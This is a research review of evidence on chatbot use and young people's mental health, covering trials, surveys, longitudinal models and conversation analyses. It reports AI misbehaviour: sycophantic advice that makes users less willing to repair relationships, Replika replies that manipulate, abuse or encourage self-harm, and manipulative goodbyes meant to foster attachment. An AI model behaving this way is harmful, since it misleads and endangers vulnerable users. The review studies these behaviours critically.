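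In the trial whose participants were closest in age to most young users, researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another new student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot worked no better than the journal, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% in that group.

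De Freitas points out that the students who texted each other had met briefly beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Both could have put the chatbot at a disadvantage. A chatbot with a good memory might do better, but the meeting is hard to count as a flaw in the experiment, because a fellow student offers the chance to get to know someone in person. Pairing lonely new students with each other looks like a better first step for a university than giving them a chatbot.

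In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, participants were less lonely after each chat than before it. De Freitas, a co-author, notes that this benefit did not build up from one session to the next. The finding is therefore compatible with the result above, since a chat can briefly relieve loneliness without making the person less lonely two weeks later.

Users may become attached to a chatbot faster than they gain any lasting benefit. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) followed 149 people for five weeks. The researchers asked 89 of them to use ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Pi for social and emotional conversations for ten minutes a day, while the other 60 used the internet and AI as usual. Agreement with feeling attached to the AI rose by 33 percentage points in the chatbot group relative to the comparison group.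 But the suggested activities included trying to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the AI, so some participants were doing what the researchers had suggested. Feeling attached is also different from being emotionally dependent.

### Advice that takes the user's side

A single conversation with a chatbot can affect how someone sees a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 US adults, whose average age was 38. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed their actions or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic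 or non-sycophantic. The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots did.

| Experiment | How far participants felt in the right, after sycophantic advice | Willingness to repair the relationship, after sycophantic advice |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed adviser | 43% higher | 21% lower |
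| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare average ratings after sycophantic advice with those after non-sycophantic advice. Effects were smallest for real conflicts, probably because people had already made up their minds and because the conflicts and conversations all differed. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing participants. The live experiment therefore can't show how sycophancy affects someone in a violent relationship or a family breakdown.

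None of the experiments included a group that received no advice, so part of the gap may come from the critical chatbot persuading people to apologise rather than the sycophantic one talking them out of it. Either way, a user who was in the wrong would have been better off with the critical version. The experiments also measured people's intentions straight afterwards, not whether they went on to apologise.

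Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic advice as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use the chatbot again. This supports RAND's caution that young people's high ratings of chatbot advice may reflect sycophancy. For example, if a 15-year-old who has shared a friend's secret asks a chatbot whether she needs to apologise, and it assures her that she was only being honest, she may rate the advice highly even though following it may lose her the friend.

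In the first two experiments, neither the tone of the advice (warm or machine-like) nor its stated source (an AI or a person) made a significant difference to how much it swayed people. Kim and colleagues found that adolescents felt less close to a chatbot that said it had no feelings, and trusted it less, which could limit attachment. But Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that such a reminder would not protect users from bad advice, so developers would also have to make the advice less sycophantic.

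### Trials of chatbots built to help

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from chatbots designed to treat distress. In *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025) reviewed 31 randomised trials with 29,637 participants and pooled the results of 26 in a meta-analysis. They express each effect as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.

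| Outcome | Standardised mean difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Overall distress | −0.35 | −0.46 to −0.24 |
| Depression | −0.43 | −0.62 to −0.23 |
| Anxiety | −0.37 | −0.58 to −0.17 |
| Stress | −0.41 | −0.50 to −0.31 |
| Life satisfaction and well-being | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.21 |
| Health behaviours, such as not smoking | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.19 |

A negative number means fewer symptoms in the chatbot group. An effect of −0.35 means that the average person in the chatbot group had less distress than about 64% of the comparison group. This would be a worthwhile gain from a cheap tool available at night, especially for someone on a waiting list. The effects on distress were larger in people who already had symptoms than in those who were well.

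However, the evidence is poor. Feng and colleagues rated 25 of the 31 trials at high risk of bias and had low or very low certainty in the results. Participants knew whether they had a chatbot and usually rated their own symptoms, so their scores could have improved simply because they hoped it would help. In 17 trials, more than a fifth of the chatbot group dropped out, and people who found the chatbot useless may have been the most likely to leave. The interventions lasted from a few minutes to four months, and too few trials followed people up in comparable ways to show whether the benefits lasted.

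Chatbots did better than waiting lists or written information, but trials that compared them with an active alternative, such as usual treatment, found no significant difference. Part of the benefit may therefore come from getting any help at all. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of the wellness app Flourish at several institutions, reports improved well-being and recommends active comparisons in future research.

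The evidence is more consistent for depression than for anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools trials of chatbots that teach people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. It reports an effect of −0.40 on depression, close to Feng and colleagues' figure, but almost zero (−0.03) on anxiety. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that in the first trial of the therapy chatbot Woebot, college students' depression improved more over two weeks than that of a group given only information, but their anxiety did not. Results for anxiety varied widely among the trials that Feng and colleagues pooled, so their average depends heavily on which trials a review includes.

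### Why these results may not apply to ChatGPT or Character.AI

Most of the chatbots in Feng and colleagues' review work differently from the ones teenagers usually use. Eighteen of the 31 followed fixed rules and ten selected replies from a stored collection. Users often complained that such chatbots were repetitive, but developers can check every reply in advance. Only three trials tested chatbots that generate new text, as ChatGPT does. These had the largest average effect on overall distress, but their effect on depression was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

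A therapeutic chatbot can behave very differently from a consumer product that uses the same language model. *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot* (Pinna, Galletta and colleagues, 2026) describes Safespace, an app for students that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its developers limited the app to mental health topics and blocked it from making diagnoses. A second model checked each conversation for signs of suicidal thinking. If it found any, the app stopped generating replies and showed an emergency message that university counsellors had helped to write. A companion chatbot that stays in character all night has a different purpose and may have none of these controls.

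People also use apps differently outside trials. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) notes that people use self-guided mental health programs far less in everyday life than in studies, where researchers often send reminders or pay participants. An exercise that helps when someone completes it six times a week may do nothing for a teenager who opens the app twice. People may use companion chatbots more outside trials, and a trial that limits everyone to ten minutes a day can't measure the effects of using one for hours.

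Testing therapy chatbots and general chatbots in the same trial is the best way to find out whether results for one apply to the other. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or no chatbot. A trial with about 60 people in each group can detect a large difference between the two products but would probably miss a modest one.

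### Why so few minors take part

Only Kim and colleagues' experiment tested minors as a group, and it lasted about 15 minutes. The average age was between 34 and 40 in the MIT and OpenAI trial, the Replika trial and the sycophancy experiments. The UBC students were probably mostly 18 or 19. Feng and colleagues' title mentions adolescents, but they defined adolescents and young adults as people aged 15 to 39 and did not report separate results for those under 18. No randomised trial described here shows how weeks of talking to a consumer chatbot affect minors.

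Ethics is one reason, even for experiments that wouldn't deliberately manipulate children. An ordinary chatbot's replies are unpredictable, so researchers would need to watch for danger and step in. But monitoring can make participants less frank. Chandra and colleagues repeatedly reminded participants that the research team could read their conversations. Safespace's researchers chose privacy instead and could not read the chats, a choice that would be much harder to defend in a study of minors.

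Safety rules also exclude the people this research most needs. In the Safespace study, whose participants had an average age of 24, counsellors did not offer the app to students they considered at high risk. The researchers then excluded anyone with severe depression or any thoughts of self-harm. Of the 100 students invited, 20 used the chatbot enough for analysis and six completed the final survey. Excluding students at risk was reasonable, but it means a good result would not show that the app is safe for a suicidal student.

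Parental consent narrows the group further. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a parent agreed to take part and then passed a separate link to the child, who also had to agree. This works well when the child only has to read two harmless conversations, but a teenager who confides in a chatbot because they can't talk to their parents is unlikely to ask those parents to sign them up for a study of those conversations.

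Researchers could avoid some of these problems by testing changes meant to reduce risk, such as the proposed removal of manipulative goodbyes for a random half of an app's teenage users. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial in which 2,028 UK adults talked every weekday for four weeks to more or less relationship-seeking versions of a model. Researchers could adapt this method for teenagers who already use a companion chatbot by giving some of them a less relationship-seeking version than their current one. The trial would still need parental consent and a plan for emergencies.

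## Studies linking chatbot use to young people's mental health

Randomised trials have included very few minors, so evidence on how chatbots relate to teenagers' mental health comes mainly from observational studies. In these studies, young people who ask chatbots for emotional support are clearly more distressed than those who don't. Much of that gap probably exists because distressed people seek out chatbots. The few studies that followed people over time have produced conflicting results on whether chatbot use worsens mental health.

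### The Ontario study

Between May 2025 and March 2026, 39,761 students in grades 4 to 12 (roughly ages 9 to 18) completed an anonymous survey at schools in Ontario, Canada. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* reports that 8,408 of them (21.1%) had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or advice about relationships. By the researchers' definition, 57.7% of these students had serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the others, a prevalence ratio of 1.98. Medical Dialogues gives the ratio's 95% range as 1.91 to 2.04, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

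Together, these figures imply that about 35% of all the students had serious emotional problems, as defined by a cutoff score on a questionnaire. A clinician would probably not diagnose a disorder in many of these students.

A ratio of 1.98 could arise even if chatbots harmed nobody. Suppose 352 of 1,000 students are distressed for reasons unrelated to chatbots, and chatbots have no effect on anyone. If 35% of the distressed students and 14% of the others ask a chatbot about their feelings, a survey will find this:

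| | Distressed | Not distressed | Total | Share distressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked a chatbot about feelings | 122 | 89 | 211 | 57.8% |
| Did not ask | 230 | 559 | 789 | 29.2% |

The ratio is again 1.98, only because distressed students were two and a half times as likely to use a chatbot. This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect (distress) leads to the supposed cause (chatbot use). Even a chatbot that helped some students could produce the same table if distressed students were keen enough to use it.

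Harm from chatbots may also explain part of the gap in the table, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. If harm explained the whole gap and distress had no influence on who used chatbots, about 62 of the 211 users would have been distressed anyway, and chatbots would have caused the distress of another 60. Chatbots would then have made more than a quarter of the users seriously distressed, which is hard to believe when trials lasting several weeks in adults found small effects or none.

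Another possible explanation is confounding, in which a third factor, such as bullying, could cause both distress and chatbot use. A bullied 14-year-old may become depressed and also have nobody to talk to at school except a chatbot. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* reports that in a survey of 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 by the research company Surgo Health, those who had been bullied were 3.6 times more likely to be in the small group most emotionally reliant on AI.

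The Ontario researchers adjusted for demographic characteristics, loneliness, students' sense of mattering to others, and use of AI for schoolwork. This cut the excess among emotional users from 98% to 26%. The true effect could be smaller than 26%, because the survey didn't record whether emotional use or distress came first, and the adjustment can't remove reverse causation. It could also be larger, because if chatbots make some students lonelier and loneliness then makes them depressed, adjusting for loneliness hides part of the harm. The researchers describe emotional use as a possible sign that a student needs support, not as a proven cause of distress.

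### Depression and anxiety in young adults

Surveys of young adults find similar links. Neuroscience News' *One in Three Young Adults Turn to AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2026) reports that 34% of 1,500 surveyed Americans aged 18 to 24 had used a chatbot for mental health support, and 27% had done so in the past month. Recent users were more likely to have substantial symptoms of depression and anxiety. They were also more likely to talk to friends and family about mental health, which is some evidence that chatbots don't usually replace such conversations.

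However, the recent users were no more likely to seek professional help. People with more symptoms would normally seek more care, so some recent users may have been using a chatbot in place of treatment they wanted or needed. By contrast, RAND found that people aged 12 to 21 who had spoken to a doctor about their mental health were more likely to have asked a chatbot. The findings may differ because the studies covered different ages, or because some people talk to a family doctor about low mood without seeing a specialist.

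*Young People Turn to AI for Mental Health Support*, from Neuroscience News, reports that college students with severe depression, anxiety or suicidality in the 2024–2025 Healthy Minds Study were about twice as likely as other students to use AI for mental health support. The Ontario figures imply a similar ratio of two and a half to one.

A larger study, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 20,847 adults of all ages in spring 2025, of whom 10.3% used AI daily. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, daily users had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Odds can make a difference look larger than it is. About 26% of the other participants had depression at this level, and 30% higher odds would raise that share to about 31%.

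The link was strongest at ages 45 to 64, where the odds were 54% higher. It was not significant at ages 18 to 24, but only 214 people of that age used AI daily, so the survey could easily have missed a modest link. Depression did not rise steadily with use. People who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher on a 27-point depression scale than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than people who never used it.

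### Psychosis risk

Psychosis involves losing touch with reality, for example through hallucinations or fixed false beliefs (delusions). It often begins between the late teens and mid-twenties. A chatbot that agrees too readily might strengthen a delusion. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025. Of these, 846 had used generative AI and gave usable answers. The researchers grouped them by their score on a screening questionnaire for early symptoms of psychosis.

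| | Elevated risk (241 people) | Low risk (605 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Saw an AI system as a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% |
| Saw an AI system as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
| Agreed that AI had shown them how others try to control their actions | 25.3% | 6.1% |
| Agreed that AI can reveal that they are special, unique or powerful | 28.2% | 8.8% |

A high score justifies a proper assessment but is not a diagnosis, and most of the 241 people will probably never develop a psychotic disorder. People with early symptoms were no more likely than others to have tried AI, but those who did use it used it more often and in more personal ways.

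The differences in the last two rows arise partly because the questions overlap. Someone who already believes that other people control their actions tends both to score highly on the screening questionnaire and to agree that AI has shown them this. The answers therefore can't show that a chatbot created or strengthened the belief. But they suggest that many young people with such thoughts discuss them with chatbots, so it matters whether the chatbot gently questions the thoughts or endorses them.

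### Which came first?

Measuring the same people twice can help to separate cause from effect. A common method is the cross-lagged model, which uses each person's distress and AI dependence at the first survey to predict both at the second:

distress₂ = a × distress₁ + b × dependence₁ + error

dependence₂ = c × dependence₁ + d × distress₁ + error

The numbers 1 and 2 mark the two surveys. The coefficients a and c measure how far distress and dependence persist between them, and b and d are the "cross-lagged" coefficients. If b is positive, people who were more dependent at the start later became more distressed than others who had started equally distressed. If d is positive, people who were more distressed at the start later became more dependent than others who had started equally dependent.

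Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, fitted this model to data from 3,843 Chinese adolescents with an average age of 13. Depression and anxiety predicted later dependence, with d at 0.104 for depression and 0.078 for anxiety. A student whose depression was one standard deviation higher at the first survey was about a tenth of a standard deviation more dependent at the second. Dependence did not clearly predict later depression or anxiety, as b was only 0.018 for both and neither result was statistically significant.

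This result is good evidence against a large effect of dependence on distress in this group, but a small effect remains possible. The reported significance level implies a 95% range for b of about −0.01 to 0.05, and Huang and colleagues count 0.03 to 0.07 as a small effect.

The age of the data is a bigger problem. The students answered the surveys in the spring and autumn terms of 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November of that year. The paper says the students read a definition of AI that mentions ChatGPT, which can't be right for the spring survey. The definition also covered voice assistants such as Siri, which most students probably had in mind. For a 13-year-old, relying on a voice assistant in 2022 was very different from confiding in a companion character in 2026.

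The study also used a low threshold for dependence. Students rated five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree) and counted as dependent if their average was above 2. A student who disagreed with four statements and agreed with one would average 2.2. The reported rise in dependence from 17% to 24% therefore includes many mild cases.

A cross-lagged model doesn't remove all confounding either. If a long conflict at home keeps making a student both more depressed and more dependent, d can be positive even though depression did not cause the dependence. Surveying the students three or more times would let researchers compare each student's scores with that student's usual level, which removes stable differences between students.

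### Character.AI users a year later

The best data on a modern companion chatbot come from adults. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult US users of Character.AI, half of them 27 or younger, and surveyed 439 of the participants again about a year later. It measured how intensively people used chatbots, how far they used them for companionship, how much they disclosed, and their well-being, including life satisfaction, loneliness and social support.

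Zhang and colleagues propose that heavy chatbot users tend to remain heavy users, spend less time with other people and feel worse as a result. At the second survey, people who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. People who spent more time with others had higher well-being. Multiplying these two associations gives a very small reduction in well-being, about 0.02 standard deviations, through less time with others.

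The study lasted a year, but it measured time with other people only at the second survey. The links between chatbot use, time with other people and well-being therefore come from that survey alone, and the order of events could be different. Someone who became depressed during the year might have stopped seeing friends and started talking to chatbot characters. Heavy use at the first survey did not directly predict lower well-being at the second, once the model accounted for initial well-being and later use.

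Another problem is that 62.9% of the participants did not return for the second survey. Most of them had left the website where they were recruited. People with higher well-being and people who used chatbots more intensively were less likely to return. This would exaggerate the harm if, for example, thriving heavy users dropped out more often than thriving light users. Zhang and colleagues statistically corrected for drop-out using what they knew about each person at the start, but this can't account for what happened to people afterwards.

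*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) provides stronger evidence on timing because it followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months and examined whether loneliness predicted later chatbot use as well as the reverse. People who felt emotionally isolated later used chatbots more for company, and people who increased such use felt more isolated four months later, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. But the study measured emotional isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, low connection predicted more chatbot use, while chatbot use did not significantly predict a later change in connection. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* quotes the researchers warning against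 strong conclusions because their analyses were exploratory.

### The emulated trial

In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) also looked for an effect of AI use on later depression. They used target trial emulation, in which researchers specify the randomised trial they would like to run, then imitate it with data on people who chose their own treatment. Here, the "treatment" was using generative AI several times a week or more, and the comparison group used it less or not at all. The researchers tried to make the groups comparable on the characteristics the survey measured, but they couldn't correct for differences it didn't measure.

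The surveys ran from June 2024 to January 2025 and included only adults. At follow-up, frequent users scored 0.18 points lower on the 27-point depression scale than the comparison group, with a 95% range from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher. Frequent use probably didn't raise depression scores by more than about half a point on average. AI use is therefore unlikely to explain all of the 1.08-point gap between daily users and people who never used AI in the same team's larger survey. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes the researchers' suggestion that confounding may have produced the earlier findings.

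Drop-out was even worse in this study than in the Character.AI study, with only 3,109 of 19,099 participants (16.3%) taking part in the follow-up. If people whose depression had worsened were less likely to answer another survey, and this was especially true of frequent AI users, the result would look too reassuring. If drop-out is a reason to discount the Character.AI result, it is also a reason to discount this one.

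### Why the results can all be true

The four studies that followed people over time measured different things.

| Study | People | Type of use | Outcome | Did use predict a worse outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Chinese adolescents, average age 13, 2022 | Dependence on any AI, including voice assistants | Depression and anxiety | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | US adults on Character.AI, 2024–2026 | Intensity, companionship and disclosure | Well-being | Yes, but only for use at the time of the follow-up |
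| Folk and Dunn | Adults in four Western countries | Chatbots as company | Loneliness | Yes on one measure, no on another |
| Perlis and colleagues, emulated trial | US adults, 2024–2025 | Generative AI for any purpose | Depression | No |

Companion chatbots could make some users lonelier without making the average AI user depressed, because most people who use AI several times a week don't use it for company. An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If frequent use raised depression scores by six points in 3% of users and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise by only 0.18 points, well within the emulated trial's range. The researchers found no sign that the effect varied between groups, but acknowledge that they can't rule out harm to a small number of vulnerable people.

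The results of the Character.AI study and the emulated trial would also be compatible even if the whole Character.AI association were causal. In the Character.AI study, people one standard deviation above average in intensity at follow-up had well-being about 0.08 standard deviations lower, counting both the direct link and the one through human contact. An effect of that size on depression would be about half a point on the scale used in the emulated trial, which is within the trial's range of estimates.

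None of these studies followed minors who used today's chatbots. The only study that included adolescents predates these products, and the studies of modern chatbots included only adults. A 14-year-old could be more or less vulnerable than those adults, and these results don't show which.

### Does motive matter more than amount?

Several researchers suspect that young people's reasons for using chatbots matter more than how much they use them. In the survey of US adults, personal use was associated with more depressive symptoms, but use for work or school was not. A study of young adults by Maheux, Maes and Buck, summarised in RESIC's *New article publication* (2026), found that people who used AI to learn and explore had less depression, anxiety and loneliness, while those who used it for social and emotional support had more depression and anxiety. Nagata and colleagues describe a similar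 pattern among Chinese college students, whose depression was associated with using AI for companionship but not for learning.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because young people's reasons for using a chatbot partly reflect distress that the chatbot may not have caused. A girl who asks a chatbot how to stop crying at night is more likely to be depressed than one who asks it about photosynthesis, even if both get excellent answers.

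The Chinese adolescent study avoids some of this problem because it measured motives before the change in dependence. Students who used AI to escape their problems or avoid being alone later became more dependent, while those who used it for entertainment or information did not. But these motives explained little of the link between distress and later dependence. The link from depression through escape was 0.008 and through social motives 0.005, compared with 0.104 overall.

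Other results complicate the distinction between harmless schoolwork and risky emotional use. In Ontario, students who used AI more for schoolwork also had somewhat more emotional problems. In the psychosis survey, people with more symptoms scored higher on every motive, including learning, although the link was strongest for emotional support. When Fang and colleagues randomly assigned adults to personal or impersonal conversations, they detected no significant effect on loneliness or dependence. Although the experiment assigned topics rather than motives, its result suggests that talking about personal matters is not harmful in itself.

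How much people use chatbots and why they use them are also hard to separate over time. Among the Character.AI users, those who used chatbots more intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and disclosed more, even after the analysis accounted for their initial companionship use. A teenager may start by using a chatbot for homework and gradually begin to confide in it. Intensity, companionship use and disclosure had similarly small links with well-being, so that study is not evidence that motive matters more than amount of use.

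Young people's reasons for using chatbots seem to be a better clue to who is struggling than how long they use them, so those reasons are useful to parents and clinicians whether or not they cause harm. Tracy Vaillancourt, who co-designed the Ontario study, advises adults to ask young people why they use AI as well as whether they do. To find out which matters more for later health, researchers would need to ask the same teenagers every few weeks how long they used a chatbot, what they used it for and how they felt. They could then check whether a teenager's mood worsened after weeks of heavier use, more emotional use, or only both together.

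## Records of real conversations and users' own accounts

Surveys rely on what young people remember and are willing to admit. Conversation records show what people typed, and posts on forums such as Reddit can reveal problems that researchers didn't think to ask about. But the public records come from people who agreed to share their chats or chose to write about them, and rarely include confirmed ages. Chatbot companies hold much fuller records but publish only selected figures.

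### One set of chats, two answers

McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, used a language model to search 620,699 ChatGPT conversations for mental health content. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection from people who got free use of ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. They found 1,317 conversations (0.21%) about mental health under a narrow definition and 30,394 (4.90%) under a broad one.

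The narrow definition covered only conversations in which a real person explicitly sought help with a psychological problem. The broad one covered any conversation in which mental health came up, even in passing, so it could include a student's essay on schizophrenia or a story about an anxious detective. But the narrow definition would probably miss a boy who mentions that he has barely slept for weeks and asks how to stay awake in class. Chatbots often handled such indirect signs badly in tests, so a count that leaves them out could miss some of the most important conversations.

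The paper's abstract describes a study of adolescents, but its methods mention no selection by age, so neither figure is a share of teenagers' conversations. People who know strangers may read their chats also have a reason to leave out their worst problems.

Even the narrow figure fits RAND's survey, in which about one in five young people had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. A teenager who has 400 conversations in a year and asks about her feelings in one of them would answer yes to the survey, but only 0.25% of her conversations would be about mental health.

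### Why rare signs are hard to count

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of other conversations it correctly leaves alone. Its positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged conversations that are real cases. PPV also depends on prevalence, which is how common real cases are:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

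McBain and colleagues compared their classifier with human reviewers on 370 conversations. Its sensitivity was 87%, its specificity 95% and its PPV 67%, which together imply that about 10% of those conversations were about mental health. The same classifier would do much worse at finding something rarer. This is what it would flag in 100,000 conversations:

| Prevalence | Real cases | Real cases flagged | False alarms | PPV |
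|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 8,700 | 4,500 | 66% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 870 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 87 | 4,995 | 2% |

Almost all the conversations in every row are irrelevant, so the number of false alarms barely changes while the number of real cases falls a hundredfold.

This casts doubt on the 4.90%. If specificity was 95% across the whole collection, the classifier would have wrongly flagged about 5% of conversations, as many as it flagged in total. But 370 conversations are too few to measure specificity precisely, and it was probably somewhat higher. At 97%, the true share would be about 2%. The reviewers also answered yes or no to whether a conversation was related to mental health, which may not match the broad definition exactly. The published 95% range, 4.84 to 4.95%, covers only sampling error and makes the estimate look far more certain than it is.

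The narrow definition must have had a much lower false alarm rate than that, because it flagged only 0.21% of conversations. But McBain and colleagues don't report checking it separately, so it is unclear how many of the 1,317 were flagged correctly or how many others were missed.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's estimates of how often users show signs of serious distress.

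| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week, if 800 million use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts suicidal thoughts and implicit signs) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The last column is based on the 800 million weekly users that Platformer reported at the time. One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once.

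The share of messages is smaller than the share of users because even very distressed people ask about other things. Suppose 10,000 people each send 100 messages in a week, and 15 of them (0.15%) each send 20 messages that show strong attachment. Those 300 messages are 0.03% of the million sent. The share of users is a better guide to how many people may need help, but a company that wants a problem to look small can quote the share of messages.

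OpenAI's weekly estimates also don't show how many users have signs of suicidal planning over a year. If a different 0.15% of users showed these signs each week, nearly 8% of a stable group of users would do so over a year. If the same people did so every week, the yearly figure would still be 0.15%.

OpenAI acknowledges that signs this rare are hard to measure and that its system must accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. It doesn't report the system's sensitivity or its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged messages that are real cases. If the true prevalence is 0.05%, a classifier with 87% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.96% for half of its flagged messages to be real cases. The company's figures could therefore be too high because of false alarms or too low because of missed cases.

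OpenAI also estimates that an update reduced rule-breaking replies by 65 to 80% in real conversations on these subjects. Without the starting rate, readers can't tell how many such replies remained, because a fall from 40% to 14% and one from 1% to 0.35% are both reductions of 65%.

OpenAI does not appear to have updated its estimates of distress among users since October 2025, although ChatGPT has grown. The company's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* reports 1.2 billion users. If that is a weekly figure and the rates have not changed, about 1.8 million people a week would now show signs of suicidal planning.

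The 2025 estimates do not separate minors from adults. OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use, published in October 2026, put their average time on ChatGPT at under 15 minutes a day. Fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without stopping, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story. Even 1% would be 10,000 in every million teenage users. The story gives no figures for suicidal planning, psychosis or emotional reliance among teenagers.

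OpenAI could probably produce such figures. It already runs a separate version for teenagers, and its *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) breaks down the growth in use by inferred age. The figures would miss teenagers misclassified as adults but would still be far more informative than an average across all ages.

### What Replika users chose to share

The largest study of harmful replies from a companion chatbot also relies on selected conversations. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, analysed 35,390 excerpts of conversations with Replika that users had posted in a Reddit community. They sorted the chatbot's harmful behaviour into six categories:

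- relational transgression, such as manipulating or disregarding the user
- harassment and violence
- verbal abuse and hate
- encouraging or normalising self-harm and similar behaviour
- false or misleading information
- violations of privacy

In some excerpts the chatbot started the harmful behaviour, and in others it went along with something the user had started. A safety test that only checks whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests would miss much of the behaviour that the chatbot starts, such as a character insulting a user who has made no request.

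People tend to post exchanges that are funny, touching or shocking, and they can leave out the messages that led up to them. The excerpts therefore show the variety of harmful replies but not how often an ordinary user receives one. Replika is meant for adults, so the study also can't show whether teenagers encounter the same behaviour.

### Overreliance in teenagers' posts

Reddit posts also describe what happened around the conversations. Namvarpour and colleagues analysed 3,930 posts, and the most common theme, found in 44% of them, was the negative effects of relying on a chatbot, including guilt, trouble at school and a loss of control. Support that is always available was a theme in 40%, and a single post could count towards both.

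One user was giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another kept choosing the chatbot over studying for exams, and a third had a panic attack when they found the site unavailable. Berkane and colleagues describe a user who reported a session of about 40 hours over two days without sleeping or eating.

The 44% figure is weak evidence about teenagers in general, because the researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, then used an AI model to pick out passages, with dependence among the selection priorities. The writers' ages are also uncertain. When the team checked its age classifier on 1,000 posts, 95% of its teenage labels were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts. The classifier relied on clues such as mentions of school or parents, so it may have missed older teenagers most often.

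Namvarpour and a different team described attempts to stop in an earlier study of Character.AI's Reddit community. Berkane and colleagues report that users in that study often began with creative play or a search for support and then grew attached. Users described needing more of the chatbot, feeling distressed without it, and relapsing after trying to quit. Nagata and colleagues cite qualitative studies with similar accounts. These accounts are good evidence that some young people struggle to stop, but they can't be used to estimate what share of attempts fail, because people who quit easily have little reason to post about it.

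Some posts describe benefits that would be hard to get elsewhere. One user tried out different pronouns with a chatbot because it felt less awkward than with a person. Another practised romantic conversations and then felt confident enough to tell a crush how they felt. A teenager in Berkane and colleagues' sample realised while using a chatbot that what they had thought of as bullying was sexual assault. A user who had relied on an app to manage their mental health lost access to it because they were a minor. Such accounts can't establish that anyone's health improved, but they suggest that taking a chatbot away can also harm users.

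### What parents do not see

Teenagers and parents in Berkane and colleagues' comparison also differed widely in what they wrote about emotional support.

| Subject of the post | Teenagers' posts (1,489) | Parents' posts (139) |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Emotional support or company as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
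| AI displacing contact with people | 9% | 9% |

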